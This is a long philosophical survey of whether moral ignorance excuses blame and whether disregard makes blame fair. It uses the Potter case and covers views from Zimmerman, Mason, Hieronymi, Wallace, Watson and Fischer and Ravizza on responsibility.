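The weak point in Zimmerman's argument is the assumption that only conscious beliefs can affect our reasons for acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who goes to the park thinking only that it's time for a break from work. She may also be going because the park is pleasant and her friends often meet there, even though she isn't thinking about either. Similarly, a man planning an attack may think only about how to avoid getting caught, while believing all along that the attack is wrong. If Zimmerman were right, people could avoid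 blame by not thinking about whether what they were doing was wrong.

Zimmerman allows one possible exception, for routine acts that people do for reasons they no longer attend to. He seems to concede that a belief can influence what we do without our thinking about it, and it is hard to see why that should happen only in routine acts. So it seems better to require only a belief that the act is wrong, conscious or not. Many ordinary wrongdoers can then be blamed again, but the convinced Potter still can't be, because he doesn't believe, even unconsciously, that he is doing wrong.

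Step 2 of the regress is also open to challenge. James Montmarquet argues that we directly control how carefully we form our beliefs and so, to some extent, the beliefs themselves, just as we control both the care and the whistling when we whistle carefully. Zimmerman replies that whistling is something we do, while a belief is a state that results from what we do. He seems right about the difference, but it may not matter much, because we often blame people for the foreseeable results of their carelessness. The harder question is whether, to be blameworthy, they must have known they were being careless.

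### People who avoid finding out

Some people don't know that they are doing wrong because they would rather not know. Elinor Mason gives the example of a newspaper editor who demands a story and tells his reporters not to mention whether they are hacking phones. The editor hasn't told himself anything false, but he has an inkling of the truth and has arranged not to learn more. Mason also imagines a chief executive who wants the profits but doesn't want to hear where they came from. She borrows Michele Moody-Adams's idea that much apparent moral ignorance is "affected", and calls acting in this state *bleary-eyed* akrasia, in contrast to Rosen's clear-eyed kind.

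Rosen can accept that the editor is blameworthy if he knew that he ought to ask. Alexander Guerrero goes further, arguing that people who are unsure whether an act is permissible can be blameworthy for doing it, even if their uncertainty isn't their fault, because morality requires caution when others might be seriously harmed. Mason doubts that this principle helps with people who have no idea that anything serious is at stake. For people who do have some idea, she thinks the principle is true but compatible with Rosen's view, since they are then at fault by their own standards.

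The experiments that Hartford mentions suggest that people ordinarily judge someone like the editor more leniently than a knowing wrongdoer. This may be because they think knowledge makes a wrong worse, or because someone who doesn't check might have stopped if he had checked, whereas someone who goes ahead knowingly has shown that knowing doesn't stop him.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the same result. Suppose people think that going ahead knowingly deserves blame of 10. They think someone who avoids checking also deserves 10 if he would have gone ahead anyway, but only 4 if the truth would have stopped him. If they consider the two equally likely, they will give him the average, 7. His score is then lower because they are unsure how much he cares, not because they give him credit for his ignorance. An experimenter could separate the explanations by telling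 people what the person would have done if he had known.

A lower score wouldn't be enough to support Rosen's view in any case. People like the editor usually avoid learning a non-moral fact, such as whether anyone will be hurt, so leniency towards them wouldn't show that moral ignorance excuses. They have also chosen not to know, while the regress is mainly about people who never made such a choice.

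Other experiments concern people who forget. In an example from George Sher, a mother leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A dispute there keeps her for hours, and the dog is unconscious when she returns. Levy and Talbert suspect that we blame people like her because the bad outcome leads us to assume that they cared too little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murray and colleagues found in 2019 that people judge responsibility for forgetting mainly by whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, not by how much the person cared. This counts against the idea that ordinary blame always follows perceived disregard.

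But experiments on how people assign blame can't show whether the blame is deserved. Zimmerman already accepts that his view conflicts with ordinary practice, which he thinks is mistaken. The results matter more to philosophers who defend a theory by claiming it fits what everyone thinks.

### What we can expect of Potter

FitzPatrick accepts the first step of the regress, agreeing that it would be unfair to blame the convinced Potter for acting on a moral mistake that wasn't his fault. But he thinks the mistake *was* Potter's fault, even if Potter never knowingly did wrong in coming to make it, so he rejects the third step. On his view, people can be blameworthy for a benighting act without knowing that it is wrong.

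He argues that Potter is to blame for his ignorance because Potter could reasonably have been expected to do better. Nothing in Potter's abilities or surroundings made it unreasonably hard for him to reflect on how he did business, since Bedford Falls was full of people who would have told him what was wrong with it. Potter failed to reflect because he voluntarily exercised vices such as arrogance, laziness and contempt.

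Neil Levy replies that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could have decided to do by reasoning from what they already believe and care about. Potter gives other people's moral views as little attention as he thinks they deserve. He doesn't recognize his arrogance, so nothing in his outlook gives him a reason to correct it. He would have reconsidered only by luck or through an error in his thinking. FitzPatrick therefore expects Potter to do something that would be irrational given Potter's own beliefs and values.

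Talbert agrees with Levy about this. FitzPatrick says that adults shape their characters by their choices, but Talbert replies that if Potter didn't knowingly choose badly, he presumably made those choices because he already had milder versions of the same vices. FitzPatrick also allows that Aristotle may not be blameworthy for thinking slavery permissible, because the society he lived in made the question hard for him. Talbert asks why vices that make an easy question hard for Potter shouldn't excuse him in the same way.

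One way to defend FitzPatrick is to argue that Potter had some reason to listen. Philip Robichaud argues that people can rationally do something if they see sufficient reason for it, even if they don't think the reasons are decisive. Potter might admit that it would be good for him to hear from his critics now and then, but see no need to do it today. If so, he could have listened without any glitch. This seems true of most people with bad moral views, who usually have some doubt or some respected friend to start from. But the argument doesn't apply to a Potter who sees no reason at all to listen, and Levy can stipulate that his Potter is like that.

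Elinor Mason thinks that FitzPatrick faces a dilemma when he claims that Potter should have known better. The claim might mean that a reasonable person would have known better. This would imply that Potter fell short of a standard, but not that he is to blame for it. Or it might mean that Potter himself had some inkling that he ought to think harder, but then FitzPatrick would be relying on the knowing fault that Rosen requires. She suggests that FitzPatrick drop the claim and say simply that Potter is blameworthy because he acts viciously.

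Talbert himself rejects the first step. He thinks Potter is blameworthy even if nobody could reasonably have expected him to avoid his moral ignorance, because in keeping the money he treats George's ruin as no reason to return it. Talbert grants that a person whose act results from a glitch has an excuse, since the act doesn't express a judgement. But Levy claims that Potter would have needed a glitch to do the *right* thing. Potter's actual conduct is deliberate and follows from his own view of George.

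The two philosophers also disagree about what a case involving plants shows. Levy asks us to suppose that plants can be harmed, that this is a moral reason not to tread on them, and that we have no way of knowing this. We surely aren't blameworthy for walking across a lawn. Talbert agrees, but he points out that we are ignorant of what happens to the plants. To resemble Potter, we would have to know that the grass was in severe pain and think that its pain didn't matter. Talbert thinks that we would then be open to resentment on the plants' behalf.

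This reply seems strong because it undermines the usual support for the first step. Much of that step's appeal comes from cases like John's light switch, in which someone doesn't know what will happen. Such cases can't show that the same rule holds for someone who knows exactly what will happen and is unmoved by it. Rosen needs the cases of the capitalist and Bill to show that, but many people don't find it obvious that either of them is blameless.

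Levy and FitzPatrick also object that blameworthy people deserve certain kinds of adverse treatment, and that nobody deserves such treatment for failing to do what we couldn't reasonably expect them to do. Talbert thinks that George's complaint doesn't depend on what we could reasonably expect of Potter. When George says that Potter ought to have returned the money, he may be insisting that Potter owed him better, rather than offering advice that Potter could have used.

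### Harman and Mason on blameless belief

In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Harman (2011) also argues that people can be blameworthy for wrongs they believe to be permissible, even if they managed their beliefs responsibly. She accepts that ignorance of fact can excuse, as when someone spoons cyanide into a friend's coffee thinking it's sugar. But she thinks that failing to believe a moral truth can itself involve too little moral concern, and that people can be blameworthy for the false belief as well as the act.

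Nomy Arpaly accepts part of this. She describes a boy who grows up in an isolated community where everyone he meets is sexist and the girls never get a chance to show what they can do. She thinks his sexist belief may be a rational response to misleading evidence, in which case it doesn't show a bad will. Harman doubts that such cases are common, because she thinks people who know the ordinary facts about what they are doing usually have enough evidence that it is wrong. She also holds that people can be blameworthy for a false moral belief even when their evidence justifies it.

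Harman argues that people can be blameworthy without having mismanaged their beliefs. Her examples are a parent who forgets to collect a child from school and a doctor who forgets to check a patient's chart for allergies, though both have taken every reasonable precaution against forgetting. Elinor Mason suspects that we blame them because we don't really believe they took every precaution, since parents and doctors can set alarms, write notes and ask others to remind them. Harman also argues that a slaveholder could have come to believe the truth and so was obliged to. Mason replies that even if he had that obligation, it wouldn't follow that he was blameworthy for failing to meet it, and that Harman still has to explain how the failure reflects on the slaveholder's will.

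Mason proposes two kinds of blameworthiness. *Ordinary* blameworthiness requires people to know, at least dimly, that they are doing wrong. We blame them as members of our moral community who haven't tried hard enough to live up to standards they share with us. *Objective* blameworthiness applies to people who don't grasp those standards but have a bad will. We disapprove of them, and perhaps despise them, but we don't demand that they make amends.

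Mason tests this on Rosen's character Kleinbart, who upsets his wife by telling a funny story at a dinner party. He doesn't notice, because he doesn't care about her very much. He knows that about himself and takes extra trouble to be attentive, so he hasn't been negligent. Rosen thinks it would be unfair to blame him. Mason agrees that he has done nothing deliberately bad, but she thinks his wife can blame him in the objective way, just for being a husband who doesn't love her. If his wife learned that someone had been slowly poisoning him and the poison had destroyed his love, she would probably pity him instead.

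Mason's division explains why people feel torn about the wrongdoers of the past. She imagines an American father in 1952 who educates his son but not his daughter. Deep down he may know that he is sometimes unkind to her, and we can blame him for that in the ordinary way. But he may sincerely believe, as nearly everyone around him did, that girls have a different path in life. Mason thinks we can still condemn him for his sexism, though less severely because his circumstances helped produce it.

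On Mason's view, the indifferent Potter is blameworthy in the ordinary way and the convinced Potter only in the objective way. George can therefore fittingly despise the convinced Potter but not resent him in Strawson's sense, though Talbert thinks such resentment would be fitting too. Mason also thinks that our objective blame is fiercest when we can't find a cause for someone's badness, and that it would weaken if we discovered a genetic mutation behind it. But she accepts that there is always some cause. How much we blame the convinced Potter would then depend partly on how little we know about him, which is odd.

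### Awareness of the wrong-making facts

Johansson Werkmäster offers a simpler alternative to Zimmerman's view, which keeps his condition about control and changes the one about belief. Someone is blameworthy for an act or omission if and only if:

1. The person had volitional control over it.
2. The person did it despite being aware, at the time, of the facts that together made it wrong.

People are "aware" of a fact in this sense if they are conscious of it or could recognise it just by reflecting.

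She tests both views on Andy, a university student who has never had friends before. The charismatic leader of his new group persuades the others to bully a fellow student, Dwight, until he leaves the programme. Andy knows that Dwight is suffering badly, but he sincerely believes the bullying is right because the leader has told him that Dwight is "poison" to the programme. The table compares the verdicts on Andy, the four Potters and Pam, who smuggles an orphan out of a refugee camp while believing it's wrong.

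| | Control and a conscious belief that the act is wrong (Zimmerman) | Control and awareness of the wrong-making facts (Johansson Werkmäster) |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent Potter | Blameworthy, if the belief is conscious | Blameworthy |
| Reluctant Potter | Blameworthy | Blameworthy |
| Convinced Potter | Not directly blameworthy | Blameworthy |
| Mistaken Potter | Not directly blameworthy | Not blameworthy |
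| Andy | Not directly blameworthy | Blameworthy |
| Pam | Blameworthy | Not blameworthy |

Zimmerman could still blame Andy indirectly if, for example, Andy decided to trust the leader while believing that this was wrong and foreseeing that it might corrupt his judgement. Johansson Werkmäster replies that we would blame Andy for the bullying whether or not we found such a decision in his past. Zimmerman can also say that contempt for Andy's character is fitting even though blame is not. But that would not address Dwight's complaint about what Andy did to him.

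She adopted this second condition after rejecting one about motives, under which people are blameworthy if the facts that make the act wrong are also their reasons for doing it. That would cover a bully who enjoys Dwight's pain, but not Andy, who wants to improve the programme. The second condition avoids this problem because it depends on what Andy was aware of.

It also means that blame doesn't require a bad motive. But a bad motive can seem to justify blame even when the act is permissible. In a case from Peter Graham, James diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards his uncle Chris. He knows this is permissible, but he does it because he hates his uncle and will profit from his death. Many people think James is blameworthy. On Johansson Werkmäster's conditions, he isn't blameworthy for diverting the trolley, because that isn't wrong, though she suggests he may be blameworthy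 for *trying to kill Chris*. Zimmerman often says that people can be blameworthy for permissible acts, but his own formula doesn't cover James either, since James doesn't believe he is doing wrong. So neither formula accounts for everything that quality of will was supposed to explain.

Johansson Werkmäster adds a third condition in her final version to explain why moral ignorance doesn't excuse Andy. The condition is that the person could and should have believed the act was wrong. She thinks Andy meets it because he knew the relevant facts, had normal abilities to reason about them and wasn't in extreme circumstances.

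The addition takes her part of the way back to FitzPatrick's view, although she still rejects the first step of the regress, because she blames Andy directly for the bullying and not by way of his ignorance. Levy can now ask in what sense Andy, or the convinced Potter, *could* have believed otherwise. Both men could have if the general ability to reason about such things is enough, but perhaps neither could if they also needed a starting point in their own outlook. The case of an ancient slaveholder makes it harder to avoid choosing between these senses. Rosen thinks it would have taken a moral hero to see that slavery was wrong. If so, the third condition may excuse a slaveholder who knows how much his slaves suffer, while the first two conditions alone would make him blameworthy, as Talbert's view does.

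With or without the third condition, Johansson Werkmäster thinks that knowing an act is wrong makes people *more* blameworthy, as a bad motive does. On this view, the indifferent Potter is more blameworthy than the convinced one, but George has grounds to blame both. Hartford's example of the guilty husband suggests that such knowledge doesn't always make someone more blameworthy.

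## Whether disregard is enough to make blame fair

The second step of the two-step argument is that disregard is enough to justify blame. George has grounds to blame the indifferent Potter and the convinced Potter only if this is true. Suppose that Potter grew up among rich and ambitious men who taught him that people like the Baileys exist to be beaten in business. By the time Billy mislays the $8,000, Potter could no more return it than George could betray a friend. He knows what keeping the money will do to George and doesn't care, but it may seem unfair to blame him once we know how he came to be like this.

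### The charge of unfairness

Hieronymi (2004), in *The Force and Fairness of Blame*, examines this complaint and rejects it. She notes that philosophers often illustrate it with terrible childhoods, but that it applies equally to callous people who grew up with wealth and power. The complaint isn't an excuse of the usual kind. Someone who says that Potter took the money for his own denies that he showed disregard, whereas this complaint grants it:

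1. Potter showed disregard for George.
2. Blaming Potter imposes a burden on him.
3. It is unfair to impose this burden unless Potter meets some further condition, such as having been able to act differently.
4. Potter doesn't meet that condition.
5. So it is unfair to blame Potter.

Critics favour different conditions, such as that Potter could have responded to moral reasons or that he played some part in becoming the person he is. Hieronymi's reply applies whichever condition they choose, because she doubts that the burden of blame can make it unfair.

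The charge that blame is unfair assumes that blame does more than describe. R. E. Hobart wrote in 1934 that to blame a man is simply to say that he is a "bad act-maker". On that view, blame could hardly be unfair if it were true. But Susan Wolf objected that earthquakes and defective tyres are bad act-makers too, and we don't blame them as we blame adults. Many philosophers have concluded that blame must add something to the description, such as anger, a demand or a readiness to punish.

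Some of the burden comes from what blamers do. George might confront Potter, tell the whole town, or refuse to deal with him. Hieronymi accepts that such actions can be unfair because of what they do to Potter. George can decide whether to do them, and any of their effects may be relevant to that decision. If Potter couldn't understand a demand for an apology, for instance, making one might be unfair as well as pointless.

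But George can also blame Potter privately, while greeting him in the street as before. It is harder to say whether this kind of blame can be unfair.

### Why a true judgement isn't unfair

Hieronymi compares resentment with distrust. A man's upbringing might make him so unreliable that nobody will depend on him for anything, which makes his life difficult. It may be unfair that he grew up as he did, but his colleagues don't treat him unfairly when they distrust him, because his inability to keep his word is a good reason for distrust.

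Hieronymi thinks blame gets much of its force from the judgement of disregard. That judgement is only a description, but a description can hurt if we care whether it is true. A cook, for example, cares whether his food is bland and whether his guests think so. We care even more about standing in what she calls relations of mutual regard, and about other people recognising our goodwill. When George judges that Potter disregarded him, they no longer stand in such a relation, whatever George does next.

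This also explains why blaming someone seems to involve demanding something of them. A chess player who makes a bad move need only avoid repeating it. If Potter only resolved to be more careful with other people's money, he would still owe George an apology, because he would have done nothing to repair the damage to their relationship.

Suppose a friend now tells George that, given Potter's upbringing, it would be unfair to judge that Potter showed disregard. The friend's reason is about what the judgement would do to Potter. It has no bearing on whether Potter showed disregard, which is the question George answers in making the judgement. If George finds the evidence convincing, he has already made the judgement. He could still keep it to himself or try to forget it, but these are ways of handling the judgement, which Hieronymi calls judgement management.

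She illustrates the difference with a demon who will make someone suffer terribly if you discover a certain mathematical truth. It would be wrong to work it out. If you do, your mistake is starting the calculation, and there may be nothing wrong with the proof itself.

People can also judge unfairly by relying on bad reasons. A loan officer who concludes from a stereotype that a customer will default is unfair to her, even if she does default. But anyone who charges George with unfairness accepts that Potter showed disregard, and may as well accept that George has good evidence of it. Hieronymi concludes that the charge makes no sense when applied to George's judgement.

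A critic could agree that George does nothing unfair and still think it unfair that Potter *suffers* the judgement. Hieronymi takes this objection seriously, because it can seem unfair that someone knows a private fact about you even if he learned it innocently.

Hieronymi tests the idea by imagining a coworker who constantly belittles and manipulates people. Because of her history, the coworker can't treat others with respect, but it hurts her that they think she is selfish. You have a pill that would make you forget your accurate judgement of her, with no side effects. If the judgement were unfair to her, you should have at least some obligation to take the pill. Hieronymi thinks you might have such an obligation if you had stumbled on someone's private information, but finds it implausible in the coworker's case. She suggests that people generally deserve the force of such a judgement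 when it is accurate, except in special cases involving privacy.

This test is slightly imperfect because you have to work with this woman, so your need to remember how she behaves might outweigh a real obligation to forget. But even if you were about to move abroad and would never deal with her or her colleagues again, it would still seem odd to say that you owe it to her to take the pill. Hieronymi admits that she has no general theory of what makes a state of affairs unfair, so her principle rests largely on cases like this one.

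### What resentment adds to the judgement

We can judge that someone showed disregard without resenting them. We may forgive them without changing our minds about what they did, find them too contemptible to resent, or decide to put up with demeaning remarks from an insecure relative. Hieronymi infers that resentment reflects several judgements, including how serious the disregard was and what standing the people involved have. She thinks considerations of fairness can count against these judgements taken together only if they bear on whether the judgements are true.

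Her account therefore complicates the second step. Brink and Nelkin note that we don't hold a small child to account even when he acts with ill will. Hieronymi can explain this by saying that resentment would give the child's will an importance it doesn't yet have. If so, disregard alone isn't enough for blameworthiness, because it must also be significant and come from someone whose will matters to us as an adult's does.

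Potter's upbringing could still count in his favour if it changed what his disregard meant. If someone had turned him into a mere instrument of another person's will, George would be wrong to take the theft as showing Potter's own attitude toward him. But Hieronymi doubts that "he couldn't help it" is enough by itself to change that meaning. If Potter sees George's ruin clearly and thinks it unimportant, George has learned how little he matters to Potter, even if Potter was always going to think so.

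Someone might object that resentment isn't a set of judgements, since people can keep feeling it after learning that nobody wronged them. Hieronymi can accept this, because her conclusion would still hold on any theory on which emotions can fit or fail to fit the facts. The more serious objection is that resentment includes a demand or a threat, and that demands and threats have to be fair.

### Wallace on fair demands

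R. Jay Wallace raises this objection in passages that Hieronymi quotes from *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments*. He argues that blame would be superficial if it only described what someone had done. He thinks that to hold people responsible is to hold them to a demand, and that the "natural expression" of resentment is sanctions such as avoidance, reproach and denunciation. Because of this connection with sanctions, he thinks we should hold people to the demand only if doing so is fair. He considers it unreasonable to expose people to such harms if they lack the general power to grasp the reasons behind the demand and comply with them.

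Wallace could still allow George to blame Potter, because Potter may have this general power even though his upbringing made it inevitable that he wouldn't use it. But if Potter lacked the power, Wallace would say it was unfair to blame him however little he cared about George, so disregard wouldn't be enough to make him blameworthy.

Wallace could grant Hieronymi that George's judgement is true and that its effect on Potter can't make it unfair, but he would deny that George blames Potter merely by making it. Hieronymi worries that this reply turns resentment into an instrument of punishment, which we decide to threaten people with in case they misbehave. She expects Wallace to reject that description, since he argues at length against treating blame as a threat or as revenge. But she thinks he must then explain why exposing people to resentment is neither.

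She also concedes to him that some attitudes may include the judgement that someone deserves bad treatment, and that those attitudes would depend on whatever makes the treatment fair. But she doesn't believe Strawson had those attitudes in mind, so their disagreement is partly about which attitude to call resentment.

We can try to decide between them by supposing that George discovers the theft the morning after Potter dies. George can't reproach or shun Potter, and demanding anything of him would be pointless. George could still resent what Potter did, and that doesn't seem to be a mistake. This favours Hieronymi, although Wallace can answer that an attitude may have a natural expression even when circumstances rule that expression out.

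### Watson and the case of Robert Harris

Gary Watson (2012) also connects resentment with communication in *La responsabilité et les limites du mal*, the French translation of an essay from 1987. He develops Strawson's idea that resentment expresses a demand for reasonable regard. He argues that such a demand makes sense only if the person we address it to can understand it, which is why resentment of small children is at least partly out of place. Resentment has the form of a complaint against a person even if we don't tell him about it.

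This explanation may exempt too many people from blame. If people can understand a moral demand only when they share some basic values with whoever makes it, then someone who rejects those values completely cannot understand the demand, and their extreme evil would exempt them from blame.

Watson's example is Robert Harris. In July 1978, Harris and his younger brother Daniel, who were planning a bank robbery in California, took a car from two sixteen-year-old boys who were eating lunch in it. Harris promised not to hurt the boys and then shot both dead as they tried to leave. About fifteen minutes later, he ate one of the hamburgers they had left and laughed at Daniel for feeling sick. Some of the other men on death row planned a party for the day of his execution.

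Few people have shown disregard more plainly than Harris, and most readers will blame him without hesitation. But he had suffered terribly, and people who learn this often find that their anger no longer seems so simple. They still think he didn't care about the boys, and they may also think he could understand what was wrong with killing them.

A history like this could make us less ready to blame Harris in several ways. We might think it explains the murders so completely that he has nothing left to answer for. But everyone's conduct has some explanation, so this thought would threaten all blame unless we could say what is special about his case. We might also feel sympathy for the child he was, which is hard to combine with anger at the man. Or we might suspect that we would have turned out like him if we had been through the same things, and doubt our right to condemn him.

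Craig Agule argues that blame and sympathy are both fitting in cases of this kind but conflict with each other. He therefore thinks these cases should lead us to ask whether and how to blame, and that we can learn less from them about who is responsible than philosophers have assumed. If so, the second step can be true of Harris even though it is hard to keep blaming him once we know his past. Doubts about our own right to condemn him also don't affect whether he is blameworthy, because they are about us.

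Hieronymi gives a further reason not to infer that blame is unfair. It is unfair that anyone has such a childhood, and this creates obligations to prevent it where possible. But on her view, the unfairness of the childhood doesn't make each of its effects unfair, and it isn't unfair to judge accurately what the man later did.

In a later essay, *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996), which Hieronymi discusses in her notes, Watson distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. When we call Potter callous, we attribute his conduct to him and criticise both it and him by a moral standard. Watson calls this the *aretaic* side of responsibility, from the Greek word for excellence. We hold Potter *accountable* when we also think that some further response is appropriate, such as resentment or adverse treatment. Watson doesn't regard aretaic criticism as superficial, but he thinks that only accountability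 raises questions of fairness, because holding people accountable imposes demands on them and can damage their interests. He therefore thinks it is fair to hold people accountable for a wrong only if they had some control over it or some way of avoiding it.

So Watson can accept most of what Hieronymi says about the judgement of disregard, but he would count that judgement as criticism of Potter's values and deny that it settles whether George may resent Potter. The three philosophers disagree mainly about unexpressed resentment.

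| Could the burden on Potter make this unfair? | Hieronymi | Wallace | Watson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging that he disregarded George | No | No | No |
| Resenting him in private | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reproaching or shunning him | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hieronymi doesn't think resentment can be separated from aretaic criticism in the way Watson needs. Once George has judged that Potter seriously disregarded him and that Potter's will matters, he has no further decision to make about resenting him. But brooding over the theft every night is something George does, like looking for evidence or trying to forget. He can decide whether to do it, so this may be where fairness has a place in his private life.

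### Whether indifference excuses

Watson presents it as a paradox that extreme evil might put people beyond blame. In *Indifference as excuse*, Wieland and Vanderveen (2023) defend a similar conclusion, that the more wrongdoers act from indifference, the less blameworthy they are in one important sense.

Wieland and Vanderveen's main character, Solomon, is a philosophy professor who thinks women are worse at abstract thought. He doesn't read his female colleagues' work or listen to them in meetings. In one version he enjoys the old boys' network and sees nothing wrong with it. In another he has discriminated against women all his life and isn't strong enough to face this. If someone told this second Solomon gently that he had been unfair, that others in his field had done the same, and that people would help him do better, he might change, while the complacent Solomon would take no notice.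 Wieland and Vanderveen think the complacent Solomon is the worse person but less blameworthy.

They take interpersonal blame to be the thought that someone shouldn't have done something and that one expected more of him. Their argument then goes as follows:

1. People are blameworthy for a wrong only to the extent that it makes sense to have expected better of them.
2. It makes sense to have expected better of them only if they acted with at least some concern for what made the act wrong.
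3. So people who acted from complete indifference aren't blameworthy.

The expectation means that the person should have done better, given what he actually cared about, not that he was likely to. Wieland and Vanderveen agree that Solomon also ought to have cared more, but they don't think this judgment amounts to interpersonal blame. They think such blame is meant to appeal to someone's motivation to do the right thing because it is right. The appeal respects him as a moral agent even if he ignores it, but it makes no sense if he has no such motivation.

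We can still blame an indifferent person in what they call a detached way, for example by expressing our frustration or showing others that we object to his conduct. They add that most wrongdoers aren't completely indifferent, so few would have a full excuse. But if they are right, the second step is false of the indifferent Potter, the man it was meant to cover. His lack of concern for George would help to excuse him, and George would have more reason to blame the reluctant Potter.

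The second premise is the weakest part of this argument. Talbert's reply to Levy applies here too: George can insist that Potter owed him better, whatever anyone could have expected of Potter. A lender who knows that a borrower never repays his debts still has a claim to the money, and the borrower doesn't weaken that claim by caring less about it. Wieland and Vanderveen distinguish this kind of expectation from the kind they associate with blame, but they don't give George enough reason to think that his resentment depends on the second kind. Any concern the reluctant Potter still has may explain why a reproach could affect him, but George resents and reproaches him for failing to show concern.

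Gunnemyr and Touborg (2023), in *You Just Didn't Care Enough*, distinguish what makes people blameworthy from how blameworthy they are. Wieland and Vanderveen also suggest, though they don't defend it in general, that other things being equal, the greater the lack of concern behind a wrong, the less blameworthy the wrongdoer.

This principle has a strange result when we combine it with the earlier example of weighing gains and losses. Suppose several men could each gain 9 by keeping money whose owner would lose 10, and each should give the owner's loss a weight of 1. A man who gives it a weight of 0.91 returns the money and does nothing wrong. A man who gives it a weight of 0.89 keeps the money, as does a man who gives it no weight. According to the principle, the man at 0.89 is much more blameworthy than the man at 0, even though with slightly more concern he would have returned the money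 and done nothing to be blamed for.

This pattern makes sense for disappointment, since we are often most disappointed in people who came close to doing the right thing, but it is much less plausible for resentment. George could reasonably be more disappointed in the reluctant Potter and more resentful of the indifferent one. Wieland and Vanderveen mention the alternative that people need a certain amount of concern to be blameworthy at all. This avoids making the man at 0.89 more blameworthy than everyone who cares less, but it still excuses the man at 0, and the lender's claim is a reason to reject that too.

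### Accuracy, desert and expression

When people ask whether blame is fair, they may be asking whether it is accurate, whether the wrongdoer deserves it, or whether anyone should express it. George's resentment is accurate if Potter showed him serious disregard and Potter's will matters as much as the resentment implies. Accuracy is the closest of the three to blameworthiness. If blame is fitting whenever it is accurate, Hieronymi's argument supports the second step, from disregard to blame, when the disregard is serious and comes from someone with the right standing. Wallace and Watson would add that blame isn't fitting unless it is also fair to hold the person to the demand.

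Desert is about whether it is fair for Potter to bear a burden, and the answer can depend on the burden. If Hieronymi is right, Potter deserves George's low opinion of him simply because it is true. It doesn't follow that he deserves to go to prison, and Hieronymi leaves open whether wrongdoing by itself can justify making someone suffer.

Whether Potter deserves George's judgement is also a separate question from whether George judged fairly. If George has always disliked Potter and so jumps to the conclusion that he kept the money, George is being unfair, but Potter deserves the judgement if it is true. Suppose instead that Potter kept the money by mistake, but strong, misleading evidence convinces George that he stole it. George hasn't judged unfairly, but Potter doesn't deserve to have George think so badly of him.

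Even accurate and deserved blame may be better left unsaid. Hieronymi mentions wrongdoers who are already reproaching themselves, and others whose present suffering makes it unkind to confront them. If George has done the same thing he blames Potter for, she thinks even his unspoken indignation may be out of place. But a neighbour who hasn't done it could still be rightly indignant, so George's hypocrisy doesn't make Potter any less blameworthy.

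Wallace thinks that we have a general reason to express resentment and indignation, because doing so shows our commitment to moral standards and helps maintain a moral community. Menges (2014), in *How Not to Defend Moral Blame*, replies that sadness can do this too. If a friend reveals something you told her in confidence, you may be sad that she wronged you, and this sadness shows that you care about the norm she broke. Sadness represents the wrong as a loss, while resentment represents it as an insult or a threat. Sadness also doesn't involve a wish to teach her a lesson or make her feel bad, a wish that Menges suspects is part of what makes blame harmful and unproductive. He leaves open whether we should try to give up blame. Even if George would do better to tell Potter that the theft saddens him, his resentment could still be accurate, and Potter could still deserve it.

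## The capacity to respond to reasons

Suppose a three-year-old had found Billy's $8,000 and hidden it under her bed, though her mother had told her it belonged to someone else. George might have been exasperated with her, but he wouldn't have resented her as he resents Potter. Many philosophers explain the difference by saying that she barely understands why it matters whose money it is, and can't yet reliably act on what she does understand. On their view, agents can be blameworthy only if they can respond to reasons, which means recognising reasons and acting on them across a range of situations.

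Philosophers use the capacity to respond to reasons to explain why some people are exempt from blame. If they are right, the argument's second step, from disregard to blame, holds only for people who have this capacity. We then need a way to tell who has it, and the hardest people to classify are those who recognised a good reason and ignored it.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known account in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They look at the *mechanism* behind an act, the process that actually led to it, such as ordinary deliberation or a panic attack, rather than at whether the agent could have done something else. A kind of case invented by Harry Frankfurt shows why. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson 2012) gives a version in which two people commit murder after exactly the same train of thought. A neuroscientist is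 watching the first and would have forced him to go through with it if he had shown any sign of backing out, but she never has to act. Only the second murderer could have done otherwise, yet the two seem equally blameworthy because the same process led each to kill.

Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, says that responsibility requires only *guidance control*, which depends on the process that actually produced the act, and not *regulative control*, which is access to real alternatives. People could therefore be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes determine all of it. Potter could be responsible for the theft even if his upbringing made it inevitable, provided that he took the money after the right kind of deliberation.

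### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

To find out whether a mechanism responds to reasons, Fischer and Ravizza keep the kind of mechanism the same and imagine different reasons. A *sufficient* reason to do otherwise is, roughly, one good enough that the agent ought to act on it. They distinguish three grades of responsiveness:

1. A mechanism is *strongly* responsive if, whenever it operated and there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise the reason and do otherwise because of it.
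2. A mechanism is *weakly* responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which this would happen.
3. A mechanism is *moderately* responsive if the agent would recognise sufficient reasons in an understandable pattern of situations, and would act on such a reason in at least one of them.

Strong responsiveness is too much to require. When someone acts against a sufficient reason, the mechanism behind the act isn't strongly responsive. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, nobody who gave in to temptation would be to blame.

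Weak responsiveness is not enough for responsibility, because the one reason that would change what someone does might be absurd. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* illustrates this with a shoplifter who passes the weak test but doesn't seem responsible on that basis. Requiring a response in more situations of the same sort doesn't help. In an example from McKenna, whether Edwina helps Edward might depend on whether he is wearing a Yankees cap, has just been singing a Beatles song or smells of garlic. Edwina would then respond in three situations instead of one, but she would be no more in touch with the reasons for helping people.

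Fischer and Ravizza's solution is to set a higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. *Receptivity* is the capacity to recognise reasons, and *reactivity* is the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out what each requires:

- A mechanism is *regularly receptive* if there are possible situations in which it operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises that reason. These situations must form an understandable pattern.
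- A mechanism is *weakly reactive* if, in at least one of these situations, the agent also does otherwise for that reason.

Moderate responsiveness combines the two. Some of the reasons the agent can recognise must be moral, but the reason the agent would act on need not be.

Todd and Tognazzini use the example of a man who buys a concert ticket for $50 to explain why a pattern is needed. He would have seen that $5 million was too much to pay, but not that $6 million was. Unless he could tell a story that made sense of this, we should doubt that he was responsible for buying the ticket. Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interview afterwards to bring out such a story, which the interviewer must be able to follow given the buyer's own values and beliefs.

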